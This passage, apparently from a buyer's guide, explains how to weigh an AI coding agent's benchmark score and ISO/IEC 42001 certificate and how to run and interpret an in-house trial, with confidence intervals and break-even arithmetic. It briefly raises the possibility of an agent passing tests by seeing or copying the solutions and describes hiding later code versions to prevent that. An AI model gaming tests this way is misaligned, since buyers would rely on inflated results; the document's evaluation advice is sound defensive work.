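| Benchmark score | The agent passed the automatic tests on 85% of the benchmark's tasks, under the seller's conditions | Will we get the same model, harness and settings? How many versions or settings did you try? Could the agent have seen or looked up the solutions? What is its score on the cleaner tasks? Has anyone else repeated the result? |
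| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The seller had a system for managing AI, and staff followed it where the auditor looked | Does the certificate cover this product? Who issued it, and when? Which controls did you leave out, and why? What problems did the auditor find? |

Good answers would make both documents more credible, but neither covers the buyer's own code. To test the agent on that code, the buyer can draw 100 tasks at random from those its programmers finished in the past year. It should give the agent the code as it was before each fix, and remove later versions so that the agent cannot copy the solution. The programmers who normally review changes then judge the results. It helps to mix in some of the original human fixes without telling the reviewers, because METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the human fixes they reviewed.

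Suppose the reviewers accept the agent's work on 80 of the 100 tasks. For a success rate p in n tasks, a standard 95% interval is

(p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

| Tasks | Successes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 20 | 61% to 91% |
| 100 | 80 | 71% to 87% |
| 400 | 320 | 76% to 84% |

The interval accounts only for chance in which tasks the company drew, not for a possible switch to a different kind of work next year.

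Whether 80% is good enough depends on how long it takes to check the agent's work. If a programmer needs h hours to do a task and c hours to check the agent's attempt, and redoes the task from scratch whenever the attempt fails, the agent saves time only if

p > c/h.

If a three-hour task takes one hour to check, the agent needs a success rate of only 33%, so it is worth having even at the low end of the interval from 71% to 87%. If checking takes two and a half hours, the agent needs 83%, and 100 tasks are too few to show whether it reaches that. The company should therefore time its reviewers during the trial, since neither the benchmark score nor the certificate includes checking time.

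The trial takes 100 hours of review in the first case and 250 in the second, so the company may be tempted to use fewer tasks, especially when comparing two agents. Suppose both agents attempt the same 100 tasks. The first solves 12 that the second fails, and the second solves 5 that the first fails. The first agent leads by seven points, but two equally good agents would differ by at least this much about one time in seven.

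The result also applies only to the version the company tried. If the seller replaces the model, the company can repeat the trial on 25 newer tasks. That would probably reveal a fall in the success rate from 80% to 50%, but could easily miss a fall to 70%.
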